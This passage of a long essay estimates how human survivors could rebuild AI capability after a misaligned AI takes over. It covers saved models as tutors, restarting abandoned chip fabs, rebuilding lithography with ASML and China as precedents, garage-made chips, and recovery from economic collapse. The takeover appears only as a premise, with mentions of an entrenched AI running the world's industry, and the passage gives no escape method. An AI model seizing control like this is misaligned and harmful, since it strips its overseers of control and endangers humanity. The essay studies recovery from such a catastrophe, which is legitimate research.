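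The havens are the more original part, because they would keep a practice alive, but they would be difficult to run, since they would have to turn away desperate people or risk running out of food. The proposal is designed to protect theory about safe AI while the loss of technology delays everything else, so it would preserve little about training large models and nothing about making chips. The theory would still be useful to survivors trying to avoid a second misaligned AI, but many methods for checking a model's behaviour require practice on real models, which a haven without computers could not provide.

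### A saved model as a teacher

A saved model could answer questions that an archive's writers had not anticipated, and explain the same point repeatedly to someone with little schooling. If careful survivors could keep small models running for decades, one might still be available after the last human experts had died.

There is good evidence that models can teach textbook material. In a trial at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. The results depend heavily on the tutor's design. When Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish secondary-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice, the students solved 48% more practice problems, but on an exam without GPT-4 they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints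 rather than answers largely avoided this harm. Survivors who let a model solve every problem for them could become dependent on it without learning much, which would be dangerous if their hardware was wearing out.

Hands-on skills are a harder test of what people could learn from language models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the model users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Newer models might help more, particularly if they can watch through a camera. But the trial gives little reason to expect a model to replace an experienced colleague in the laboratory.

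The saved model would be much more useful for teaching people to train a new AI model, because nearly all of that work happens on a computer. It could write the code, run small experiments, read the error messages and explain what it was doing. It might have learned some of the necessary judgement from public logbooks and millions of programmers' discussions, even though nobody had written that judgement down as rules. People could check its advice by training a small model, which needs little computing power. Its advice would be least reliable for training runs larger than any in the public record, because it would have had few examples to learn from.

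In a chip factory, the model would depend on what people told it or what its instruments measured. It could suggest likely causes of a failed batch, but someone would have to test them. As a hypothetical example, if survivors had to run 20 three-month tests one after another to find a fault, the search would take five years. A model that narrowed the search to five tests would cut this to 15 months, even if it had no more practical experience of making chips than they did.

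## Restarting chip factories that survive

If a fab's machines were intact after a takeover, survivors would avoid most of the cost of reaching level 3. They would still have to get the fab running, possibly without its former staff or suppliers. This problem arises mainly in conditions B and C, because in condition A the fabs would already be operating for the AI.

### If everyone who knew how had gone

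Cotra and Lee's debate includes a thought experiment in which every employee in the semiconductor industry vanishes, while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remain. Lee suspects that the chip factories might then stand idle for decades, because textbooks would not replace the thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something as narrow as which settings keep one machine from causing one problem. He says he does not know the industry well enough to have a strong view, and no one has ever had to restart chip factories without their staff.

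Real survivors might be better off than the people in Lee's example, because a disaster that killed at random would leave some chip workers alive. But in Lee's example, billions of other people remain, along with the power grid, the universities and every other industry. Survivors in conditions B and C would have lost much of that too.

Cotra replies that AIs will already have trained on much of this knowledge, but this would help survivors only if they had the right model. A model trained to run a fab would probably belong to a chipmaker and be stored on its servers. Survivors who took over the building might find it there, but it might be encrypted. An entrenched AI would already have it. Lee also suspects that fabs have automated most routine work and keep people mainly to fix machines that break. If so, restarting a fab would require the knowledge those people still have in their heads.

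Cotra's other reply is that AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. People could too, and a saved model could help them, but their progress would depend on how many experiments they could run as well as on how clever they were. Survivors with one fab and a storeroom of ageing chemicals could run far fewer than an AI in charge of the world's industry, which could try hundreds of changes at once in dozens of fabs.

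### What a working fab consumes

Chipmakers rarely publish how much they keep in stock, so the last column of this table gives rough estimates based on shelf lives and ordinary practice.

| Input | Who supplies it | How long a stock might last |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The local grid | Hours or days of generator fuel |
| Ultrapure water | The fab's own plant | Hours, though the plant's filters last a year or more |
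| Nitrogen and other bulk gases | A gas company's plant nearby | Days |
| Neon and other special gases | A few plants worldwide | Months |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating | Mostly Japanese companies | 6 to 12 months, even unopened |
| Blank wafers | Mostly five companies | Months at full output, years at low output |
| Masks, the patterned plates | The chipmaker or a few specialists | Years, with cleaning |
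| Spare parts | Often only the machine's maker | Weeks to years, depending on the part |
| Servicing | The machine's maker | Until its engineers leave |

The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* puts the power demand of one fab at 55 to 65 MW, and the newest fabs use more. Generating 60 MW from diesel would take about 440,000 litres a day, so survivors would need a power station. The power supply would also have to be very steady. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab dipped for about 0.07 seconds. The fab took two days to return to full operation, and Toshiba's output for the quarter fell by 20%.

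Water and gas also have to arrive continuously. A large fab can have 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water, which picks up impurities if it stands still. Gas often comes from another company. Manufacturing Today's *Linde’s $1 billion semiconductor investment strengthens US chip manufacturing* describes a complex that Linde, an industrial gas company, is building in Phoenix, Arizona, to serve only TSMC. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. A power fault at Linde in September 2025 stopped TSMC's Arizona fab for at least a few hours and ruined thousands of wafers, according to unnamed sources in Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped*. TSMC confirmed the supplier's outage but not the losses.

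Some chipmaking materials come from very few places. The lasers in DUV lithography machines need neon, and Reuters reported in March 2022 that two Ukrainian companies, which together made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, had stopped work because of the Russian invasion. Chipmakers got by on stocks, recycling and other suppliers. In 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan cut off about 60% of the supply of a resin used in chip packages. Memory prices more than doubled within weeks, although one analyst later said that the industry had found plenty of substitutes within a week. In both cases, the rest of the world economy could supply the substitutes.

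Replacing a wafer supplier is slower. *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production* (Chen, 2026) reports that a wafer plant in Novara was only partly running eight weeks after a fire in July 2026. Nexperia China makes fairly simple chips in a country with a large chip industry, but it still needed 330 days to build a domestic supply chain after it lost its overseas wafers (DIGITIMES, *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days*, 2026).

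Survivors could make some supplies last longer by producing fewer chips. Suppose a fab normally uses 50,000 wafers a month and has three months' supply. At 1,000 a month, those wafers would last more than 12 years. Slower production would not preserve photoresist, which spoils even if unused. Survivors would probably have to learn to make a crude version within the first year or two. This is more realistic for older processes, which use simpler photoresists.

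Masks last well but limit what a fab can make. Each set prints only one design, so a fab that made chips for car brakes would have masks for those chips but not for AI processors. To print a new design, survivors would need a working mask writer, a specialised machine that only a few companies build.

Low output would also free up machines for spare parts, because a fab has several copies of most machines. The Japanese chipmaker Renesas had seven copper-plating machines in the main building of its Naka factory, which had about 550 machines in total. If seven copies were typical, about 80 machines could make the same chips slowly and the rest could provide parts. However, some machines have no duplicates, and the same parts wear out in every copy.

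Toolmakers normally station engineers at large fabs. In October 2022, after the United States tightened its export rules, American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, and YMTC kept its fab running. So a fab can keep running for a time without its toolmakers if it still has its own experienced staff, but it is much less likely to do so without either group.

### How long restarts and start-ups have taken

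The winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021 shut several working fabs at once. Samsung's plant in Austin had advance notice, and the company said it was able to protect its equipment and wafers (Fortune, 2021). Power returned on 20 February. The research firm TrendForce initially expected the plant to need at least a week to resume full operation (Evertiq), but Samsung took until 31 March to get above 90% of capacity. *Austin Plant Shutdown Damage Estimated at 300 to 400 Billion KRW* (Kim) reports that the stoppage damaged about 71,000 wafers. A few days without power kept the plant from normal production for almost six weeks, even with its whole staff available.

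The Dutch chipmaker NXP, which had to shut two fabs in the same city, explains why restarting is slow. Even when a shutdown is planned, stopping takes about a week and restarting takes another two. After the storm, engineers first had to make the buildings safe and check the air for leaked gases. Then they powered up and tested just under 1,000 machines in each fab, measuring particles a thousandth the width of a hair. The cold had burst copper pipes in the air-conditioning, so workers cut a hole in the roof and lowered new units in with a 350-ton crane. About 20 people had stayed at each site around the clock to monitor the chemical tanks. A fab abandoned for a winter would be in far worse condition and could be dangerous to enter.

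The fire at Renesas' Naka factory is a better guide to repairing damage. On 19 March 2021 a plating machine caught fire and burned about 5% of the clean room on one floor (Renesas, *UPDATE 3*, 2021). The other floor was untouched but could not produce anything alone, because each wafer has to pass through both. Toolmakers, materials suppliers and builders sent up to about 1,600 people a day to help (Renesas, *UPDATE 5*, 2021). Production restarted on 17 April at just under 10% of capacity, and by then Renesas had arranged to replace 17 of the 23 affected machines within the month (Renesas, *UPDATE 6*, 2021). Output returned to its old level on 24 June, 97 days after the fire (Renesas, *UPDATE 10*, 2021). Survivors could do much of the cleaning themselves, but they could not order replacement machines.

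TSMC took about three and a half years to bring a leading-edge process into volume production at its first Arizona fab, even though it had invented the process. Construction began in April 2021, and the first machines arrived in December 2022. TSMC (2022) planned to begin production in 2024, but in 2023 the company delayed this to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled at installing the equipment. It sent hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan (AnandTech, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). The fab made its first engineering wafers in April 2024 (Arizona Technology Council, 2024). Volume production followed in late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

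That is about three and a half years from groundbreaking, and two years from the arrival of the first machines. Survivors with an intact fab could skip the construction and most of the installation. But the remaining work depended on new machines with their makers on call, workers trained for months in Taiwan, and fabs already running the same process, and survivors would have none of these.

Few companies have revived a fab after years of disuse. Tower Semiconductor expects its Arai plant in Japan, idle since 2022, to be ready for production in late 2027, well over a year after it announced the plan (James 2026, *Tower Semiconductor revives shuttered Panasonic-era fab in $3 billion Japan photonics expansion*). Much of that time will go on new equipment that a plain restart would not need, because Tower is converting the plant to a different product. But Tower can buy the equipment it needs,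 which survivors might not be able to do.

None of these companies lost its staff, so the cases give only a lower limit on how long a restart would take. If most of a fab's workers survived and power returned within weeks, they might be making chips again within a few months. With only a handful of former workers and no suppliers, restarting even an old fab seems more likely to take several years, and the attempt could easily fail. Lee's figure of decades is believable for a leading-edge fab if nobody who had worked in one survived.

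### An old fab or a new one

Survivors with a choice should probably start with an old fab, since there are more of them, in more countries. *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers making chips at 130 nm and only five at 22 or 20 nm. Old fabs also use simpler chemicals, and their machines are easier to repair with parts from other sites. Their processes have fewer steps, so fewer chips are ruined along the way. If a process has 300 steps and each leaves 99.9% of chips undamaged, 74% survive. With 1,000 steps, nearer the number for a leading-edge chip, 37% survive. If inexperienced workers manage only 99% at each step, the old process yields 5% and the new one 0.004%.

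Chips made with older processes are much slower than modern ones. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, a 90 nm graphics card from 2006, peaked at about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Matching one H100 would take almost 3,000 of these cards, which would draw more than 400 kW. A 90 nm chip designed for AI would do better, but a 90 nm fab would be more useful for making replacement controllers for solar inverters, pumps and disk drives, which survivors would need to keep their better processors running.

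A fab of intermediate age might be the best one to restart. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, was a 28 nm design that could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. About 22 of them would match an H100's peak at that precision, though their memory was far too slow to run a large language model well. DUV machines can print 28 nm chips, and plants such as Samsung's in Austin make them. Survivors would still have to salvage memory chips or make them in a different kind of fab.

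### How a failed restart would look

A failed restart might not look like a breakdown. The machines could all run, and the wafers could come out looking normal, but few of the chips would work. The share that work is the *yield*. If harmful defects fall at random, a simple estimate is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of harmful defects per square centimetre.

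| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 0.5 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip, about the size of an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 45% |
| 1 | 61% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 8% | Practically none |

A dirty fab could make useful small chips long before it could make a working large one. Engineers can also design chips to tolerate some faults. The Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3 had eight cores of one type, but Sony used only seven, so a chip with one bad core could still be sold.

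The formula does not cover a mistake that ruins every chip, such as a contaminated chemical. In January 2019, TSMC traced low yields at one of its fabs in Taiwan to a batch of photoresist containing a component that a supplier had treated incorrectly. It expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter. TSMC had years of records showing what normal wafers looked like, and a supplier that could examine its own product. Without these, survivors might see the same low yields and not know which of hundreds of steps to suspect.

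Survivors could find a single faulty step among 300 by replacing half of the steps with versions known to work, checking whether the yield recovered, and repeating the process with the half that contained the fault. This would take up to nine rounds, or 18 months if each batch took two months. But the known good versions would normally come from another working fab, which survivors might not have. The search could also fail if two steps were faulty, because fixing only one might not restore the yield.

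Each round of testing would use up materials that nobody was making. If the photoresist lasted a year, survivors could complete six rounds before it expired, enough to narrow 300 possible causes to about five. They could keep using the photoresist after that, but it would then be another possible cause.

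## Rebuilding the machines that make chips

A restarted fab would depend on machines that nobody was making any more. Survivors could keep it running for some years by taking parts from duplicate machines, but after that they would have to build replacements or lose level 3. To reach level 4 without a surviving leading-edge fab, they would have to build some of the most complicated machines ever made. The closest real test is China's effort to make its own lithography machines, which began in 2002.

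### How lithography prints a circuit

Chipmakers build a circuit in layers, repeating the same steps for each one. They spread photoresist over a wafer and bake it. The lithography machine lines the wafer up with marks from earlier layers and shines light through a mask. A lens shrinks the mask's pattern, usually to a quarter of its size, and projects it onto one patch of the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer and prints the next patch. The light chemically changes the photoresist so that a liquid can wash away the exposed parts. The remaining photoresist protects the silicon underneath while other machines etch or alter the bare areas. A modern chip has dozens of layers, and each has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres.

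The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the photoresist, the mask and the skill of the engineers. It can't go below 0.25, and 0.3 is very good. The table uses 0.3, so its figures are close to the best case.

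| Type of machine | Wavelength | NA | Finest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line (mercury lamp) | 365 nm | 0.65 | 168 nm |
| Dry DUV, krypton fluoride (KrF) laser | 248 nm | 0.93 | 80 nm |
| Dry DUV, argon fluoride (ArF) laser | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| Immersion DUV, ArF laser | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |

*Immersion* machines keep a thin layer of very pure water between the lens and the wafer. The water shortens the light's wavelength from 193 nm to about 134 nm, so the same laser can print finer lines. The machine has to keep the water free of bubbles while the wafer moves quickly back and forth beneath it.

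Fabs can print finer patterns by *multiple patterning*, printing one layer in several exposures, with each new set of lines falling between the previous ones. This is how they make 7 nm chips on immersion machines. The finest lines on these chips are actually about 20 nm wide. Every extra exposure adds steps and another chance of misalignment.

EUV needs a completely different machine, because air and glass both absorb the light. The light has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that the light comes from firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which produces plasma at 200,000°C. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light that reaches it, so after ten mirrors less than 3% is left. The source therefore has to be extremely bright, and the mirrors,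 which take months to make, have to be almost perfect.

### What it took ASML

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of commercial EUV machines and has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components.

The original development also took decades. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began commercial production of 7 nm chips with immersion DUV in 2018, 30 years later. For EUV, 23 years passed between the founding of an industry consortium in 1997 and TSMC's first 5 nm chips in 2020.

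ASML had a working EUV prototype by 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV did not appear until 2019. Most of the development time therefore went into turning a working prototype into a machine that fabs could run all day at a profit. ASML tried xenon in the light source before settling on tin. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep the work going, and TSMC's engineers tested the machines on real wafers. Nikon and Canon, which already made good lithography machines, never brought EUV to market.

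Survivors would not have to make a profit. A machine that printed five wafers an hour and broke down every week would be a commercial failure, but it might be enough for a society that wanted a few thousand chips. An estimate of when survivors might print something useful should therefore fall between the points on ASML's timeline when it built its first prototypes and when it succeeded commercially.

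### China's attempt

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was for years China's main hope. The AI Futures Project traces its history from 2002, when the state assigned it to build a DUV machine. It sold about $50 million worth of KrF machines in the early 2010s, then stopped because customers weren't interested. It had a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011, nine years after it started, but sales were negligible. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch such a machine on in a fab. Those chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML, but survivors would have no alternative and would presumably take the risk.

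SMEE seems to have done better recently with older types of machine. In November 2026 it said that its i-line and KrF models were in volume production, that Chinese companies made more than 90% of their key parts, and that production lines had put over ten million wafers through them (21世纪经济报道, *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相*, 2026). These are the company's own claims, and the wafer total may be modest. A good KrF machine can print about 200 wafers an hour, or 1.6 million a year, so if SMEE counts every pass through a machine, about six machines could reach ten million in a year.

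Immersion DUV has moved faster. Yuliangsheng, a company with ties to Huawei, started in about 2022 and had a 28 nm prototype on trial at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, by 2025. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and begun production, with plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had already been delivered.

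By September the target for 2026 had apparently risen to 12 machines, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The new target may not cover quite the same machines as the earlier one, because the July reports named a different company. Chipmakers were still testing the machines on simpler chips than the AI processors they are meant to make.

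According to the same report, these machines rely partly on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market. Some prototypes also use foreign light sources. If the report is right, China's most advanced lithography machine relies on foreign-made lenses, the part that is hardest to make.

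The EUV project is further behind. Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. It fills most of a factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is the size of a school bus. It produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The builders included former ASML engineers, and people close to the project said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. They salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while a camera over each desk recorded their work.

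The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. On 29 September 2026, a Huawei director still described EUV as under development and said that China relied on DUV, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026).

### How long it might take

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, used ASML's history in two ways to estimate when Chinese machines would reach large-scale commercial use. The industry-level method adds the time the world's industry needed to the date when China started. For immersion DUV, that means adding 30 years to 2002, when SMEE began, or adding 27 years, counted from ASML's first KrF machine, to 2011, the date of SMEE's first KrF machine. The product-level method matches China's best machine to an old ASML model and counts how long ASML took from there. The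 group judged the 2025 DUV prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007, which were 8 to 11 years away from 7 nm production.

| Large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines | Industry-level method | Product-level method |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | 2032 to 2038 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | 2038 to 2044 | 2037 to 2039 |

The group's starting estimates are therefore the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. Both methods rely on one company's experience. According to the forecast, China could beat these dates because it knows which approaches worked, can steal designs and hire people who have built the machines, and may get a lot of help from AI. But it could also take longer, because its suppliers are less experienced than Zeiss was and its chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them.

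The news of production a month later doesn't refute the forecast, though ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated it as an embarrassment. The forecast was about when machines making 7 nm chips would be in large-scale commercial use, and it already accounted for the 2025 prototype and its makers' plan to start mass production in 2027. Five machines that still need testing are far from large-scale commercial use. Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* points out that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, after two decades of steadily improving their yield and speed.

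However, the news is evidence for the early end of the range. Production began about a year ahead of the reported plan, and the customers include SMIC and other leading chipmakers. The AI Futures Project had said real use in fabs would be the most informative sign of progress.

The bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV. Its analysts expected high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines in two to five years (2028 to 2031), according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. That is earlier than any date in the table, but the analysts may have had an easier milestone in mind, since a machine can sell in large numbers for 28 nm chips years before it is good enough for 7 nm. They based their view partly on patents for lasers and light sources, which put China about where ASML was in 2004. Patents are only weak evidence of whether a machine works reliably.

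Outside assessments of China's EUV efforts are gloomier. UBS expected no viable Chinese machine within a decade. Korean specialists gave a similar view in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), after the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex announced an EUV light source with 90% Chinese components. The light source's reported performance was far below what a fab needs. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University, recalled the excitement over a Chinese ArF machine a few years earlier and said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. These views are compatible with the Shenzhen team's hopes for 2030, since a prototype could print a few working chips many years before anyone had a viable product.

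### What China had that survivors would lack

China's effort has had advantages that would be hard to reproduce after a takeover.

| What China had | What survivors might have |
|---|---|
| Machines to copy, including about 180 DUV machines imported from 2021 to 2024 | Machines in abandoned fabs, if they could reach them |
| Former ASML staff, and thousands of engineers on the EUV project alone | A few scattered specialists |
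| Foreign lenses, lasers and spare parts, some of them second-hand | Whatever they could salvage |
| Working fabs in which to test new machines | One restarted fab, or none |
| Companies that make the other machines a fab needs | No such companies |
| Tens of billions of dollars and an intact economy | Whatever was left over after food and power |

Survivors could come close to matching only the first row. If the AI was gone and nobody else wanted the fabs, survivors might have more machines to take apart than China did. A Zeiss lens in an abandoned machine should last for decades if it stays clean and dry. The laser is a bigger worry, because its gas chamber wears out within a few years of heavy use. Building a new laser for an old lens would be far easier than building a whole machine, and resembles what China has done.

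Survivors could also copy the Shenzhen training scheme, which needs little more than old machines, cameras and patient young people. A saved AI model could help with the control software, which runs to millions of lines in an EUV machine. It would help less with grinding lenses or polishing mirrors.

Besides lithography machines, a fab needs equipment to etch, lay down films, polish and measure, and China already had companies that made it. One of them, AMEC, founded in 2004, sells 54 types of machine and has more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Its success suggests that these machines are easier to reproduce than lithography machines, but AMEC needed 22 years to get this far and had a huge chip industry to sell to.

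Someone has to manage the work of building these machines. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein described Huawei as the project manager for thousands of vendors and customers, who have to coordinate their work because a prototype achieves nothing on its own. A small society would need fewer vendors and customers but would still need the same range of skills.

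Nobody has tried to build a lithography machine from a position as weak as the survivors'. SMEE took nine years to produce a 90 nm prototype in a growing economy that could import what it lacked, so nine years looks like a minimum for a dry DUV machine made mostly from new parts. Two or three decades seems a more reasonable guess for survivors in condition C, and EUV would probably take longer than a working lifetime. Both estimates start from the point at which the survivors have a functioning industrial economy.

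### Chips made at home

People have made much simpler chips with very little equipment. In 2018, Sam Zeloof, a secondary school student in New Jersey, made a chip with six transistors in his parents' garage. His second chip, made in 2021, had 100 transistors and features of 10 micrometres (10,000 nm). Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, had features of the same scale and about 2,300 transistors. Zeloof had no clean room, and he needed no lithography masks because he projected the pattern with a modified video projector, through a microscope that shrank the image.

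But Zeloof depended on existing industry. He bought surplus wafers that a factory had already coated with two of the most delicate layers. His furnace, vacuum pumps and electron microscope were second-hand commercial equipment, and his projector contained chips far more advanced than his own. He reported that at least one of the 15 chips in one batch worked completely and at least two more mostly worked.

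Hacker Fab, a student group at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes plans for home-built chipmaking tools, including a projector-based lithography machine that prints features of a few micrometres. Students at the Rochester Institute of Technology made much smaller transistors, of about 250 nm, in 2006, but they used industrial machines of the kind survivors would be trying to replace.

Survivors could probably reach Zeloof's level within a few years if they had salvaged equipment, a stock of wafers and someone who knew the chemistry. Such chips could replace simple controllers but would be no use for AI. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, 800 million times as many as Zeloof's second chip. The Intel 4004 carried out about 60,000 instructions a second. Even if each instruction did a full multiplication or addition, which it couldn't, a model with a billion weights would need more than nine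 hours to produce one token.

Electron beams can draw much finer lines without a lithography machine. A converted electron microscope can write lines tens of nanometres wide, but only one point at a time. With a beam current of one nanoampere and a photoresist that needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, covering one square centimetre takes 28 hours. An H100-sized chip, with a third of its area exposed, would take three days per layer and about six months for 60 layers. That is far too slow to make the chips for a cluster, but it could be very useful for making masks, which a fab can use thousands of times.

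### What old chips could do for AI

The step from 10 micrometres to 90 nm took the industry about 33 years, from 1971 to 2004. At 90 nm, AI becomes possible again, though at a high cost. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, the 2006 graphics card, has 128 calculating units, and each can do a multiplication and an addition 1.35 billion times a second:

128 × 2 × 1.35 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second

A thousand H100s peak at about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it would take 2.9 million cards to match them. At 155 W each, the cards would draw about 450 MW before cooling, which is the output of a fair-sized power station. The H100s would draw 0.7 MW.

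The comparison understates what the old process can do, because Nvidia designed the 8800 for games. The chip uses some of its silicon for graphics, and it calculates with 32-bit numbers. Most AI training needs only 16 bits for its multiplications, and circuits for 16-bit multiplication are much smaller. On the H100, the specialised 16-bit units are about 15 times as fast as the general 32-bit units. If a purpose-built 90 nm chip gained as much over the 8800 at the same power, it would perform about 5 trillion operations a second.

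GRAPE-DR, a Japanese chip for scientific calculations, partly tests this because it also used a 90 nm process. It did 0.51 trillion 32-bit operations a second on about 65 W, which made it three and a half times as efficient as the 8800 before any saving from shorter numbers. A 15-fold gain therefore looks plausible.

| Chip | Process | Peak, trillion operations a second | Needed to match 1,000 H100s | Power of the chips |
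|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 90 nm | 0.35 (32-bit) | 2.9 million | 450 MW |
| GRAPE-DR | 90 nm | 0.51 (32-bit) | 2 million | 130 MW |
| Purpose-built AI chip (hypothetical) | 90 nm | 5 (16-bit) | 200,000 | 31 MW |
| Google's first AI chip | 28 nm | 92 (8-bit) | 22,000 | 1.6 MW |

The last row compares 8-bit speeds, and Google's chip could run models but not train them. Even so, the gap between 90 nm and 28 nm strengthens the case for restarting a 28 nm fab.

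Making 200,000 chips need not take long, provided they are small. Suppose a 90 nm fab completes 1,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm across, with one harmful defect per square centimetre. If each chip were as large as the 8800's processor, nearly 5 cm², under 1% would work, and making 200,000 would take about 17 years. If the designers split each chip into four of 1.2 cm², 30% would work, and the fab could finish in about five months.

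Memory would be harder. A thousand H100s have 80 terabytes of fast memory, and a typical memory chip of the 90 nm period held 64 megabytes. Survivors would need 1.25 million of these chips, made in a different kind of fab. They would also have to wire everything together. Processors spend more time waiting for each other as their number grows, so a cluster of 200,000 slow ones might waste most of its theoretical speed.

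A smaller, more realistic goal is to train a model like Marin's Snowball, which two eight-chip H100 servers could do in seven months at 40% utilisation. Matching the servers' speed would take about 3,200 purpose-built 90 nm chips, drawing 0.5 MW in total, and matching their memory would take 20,000 memory chips. If utilisation fell to 10%, the run would last 28 months. Survivors with any working H100s would do better to use those, so the 90 nm process would matter for AI mainly after the salvaged chips had worn out.

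## Rebuilding from a collapsed economy

The estimate of two or three decades for a new lithography machine applies to a functioning industrial economy. Survivors in condition D would not have one, so they would first have to recover farming, metals, chemicals and machine tools. The few people who have estimated how long this would take give answers from about ten years to tens of thousands of years. Most of them were considering a pandemic or a nuclear war, so they assume that nobody is trying to stop the recovery.

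If recovery never came, the loss would be permanent even with the AI gone. The philosopher Toby Ord counts unrecoverable collapse as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe, according to the EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*.

### Farming, metals, chemicals and machine tools

Food comes first because the number of people needed to grow it determines how many can do other work. Luisa Rodriguez, who wrote a research draft in 2019 and 2020 on recovery, thinks survivors could farm about as well as Britain did after its agricultural revolution, with one farmer feeding five other people. They would need crop rotation, simple machines such as seed drills, and fertiliser from manure, wood ash and crushed bones. In a town of 12,000 people, 2,000 could then farm and leave 10,000 free for other work. If 80% of the town had to farm, as in some pre-industrial societies, only 2,400 would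 be free.

Metals would be easier to get than they were the first time, because people have already dug them up and refined them. The science writer Lewis Dartnell told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that even badly corroded metal is in effect a very rich ore. Rodriguez mentions a machinist who built an entire metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

Salvage would help most with machine tools. An accurate lathe needs a long, precise screw to guide the cutter, and the first good screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. Someone who found one in a ruined workshop could use it to cut many more.

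Chemicals look harder to make. Sulphuric acid is used to make fertiliser, batteries and explosives, but people have already mined most of the sulphur in easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could roast pyrite, a common mineral, to get sulphur dioxide, though turning that into acid takes more chemistry than most people know.

Many cheap objects depend on dozens of trades. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites smelted ore and made plastic to build a toaster from raw materials, but the toaster worked for only thirty seconds in total.

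### Two estimates and how they were made

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates recovery time by adding up how long three historical transitions took. It uses about 2,000 years for the move from hunting and gathering to farming. This is roughly how long farming took to become established in the Near East, and also the length of the longest population slump in a study of radiocarbon dates covering 30,000 years. Growth from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state took about 2,500 years in a study of 23 regional histories. The transition to a modern economy took about 500 years, judging by when the share of workers in farming began to fall. The total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

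Jehn calls this an educated guess. It assumes good conditions and leaves out any wait before a transition begins, though that wait could take up most of the time. Modern humans lived for some 200,000 years before any farmed. But survivors in condition D would probably still have crops, livestock and people who knew how to raise them. If they kept these, they could skip the first transition, and Jehn's total would fall to 3,000 years.

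Rodriguez takes the roughly 250,000 years that humanity needed to reach a technological society as a rough upper bound on recovery time. She expects recovery to be much faster, partly because several regions took up farming independently once the climate settled after the last ice age. In her view, survivors could farm again within years if the climate allowed it. The main uncertainty is then how long another industrial revolution would take.

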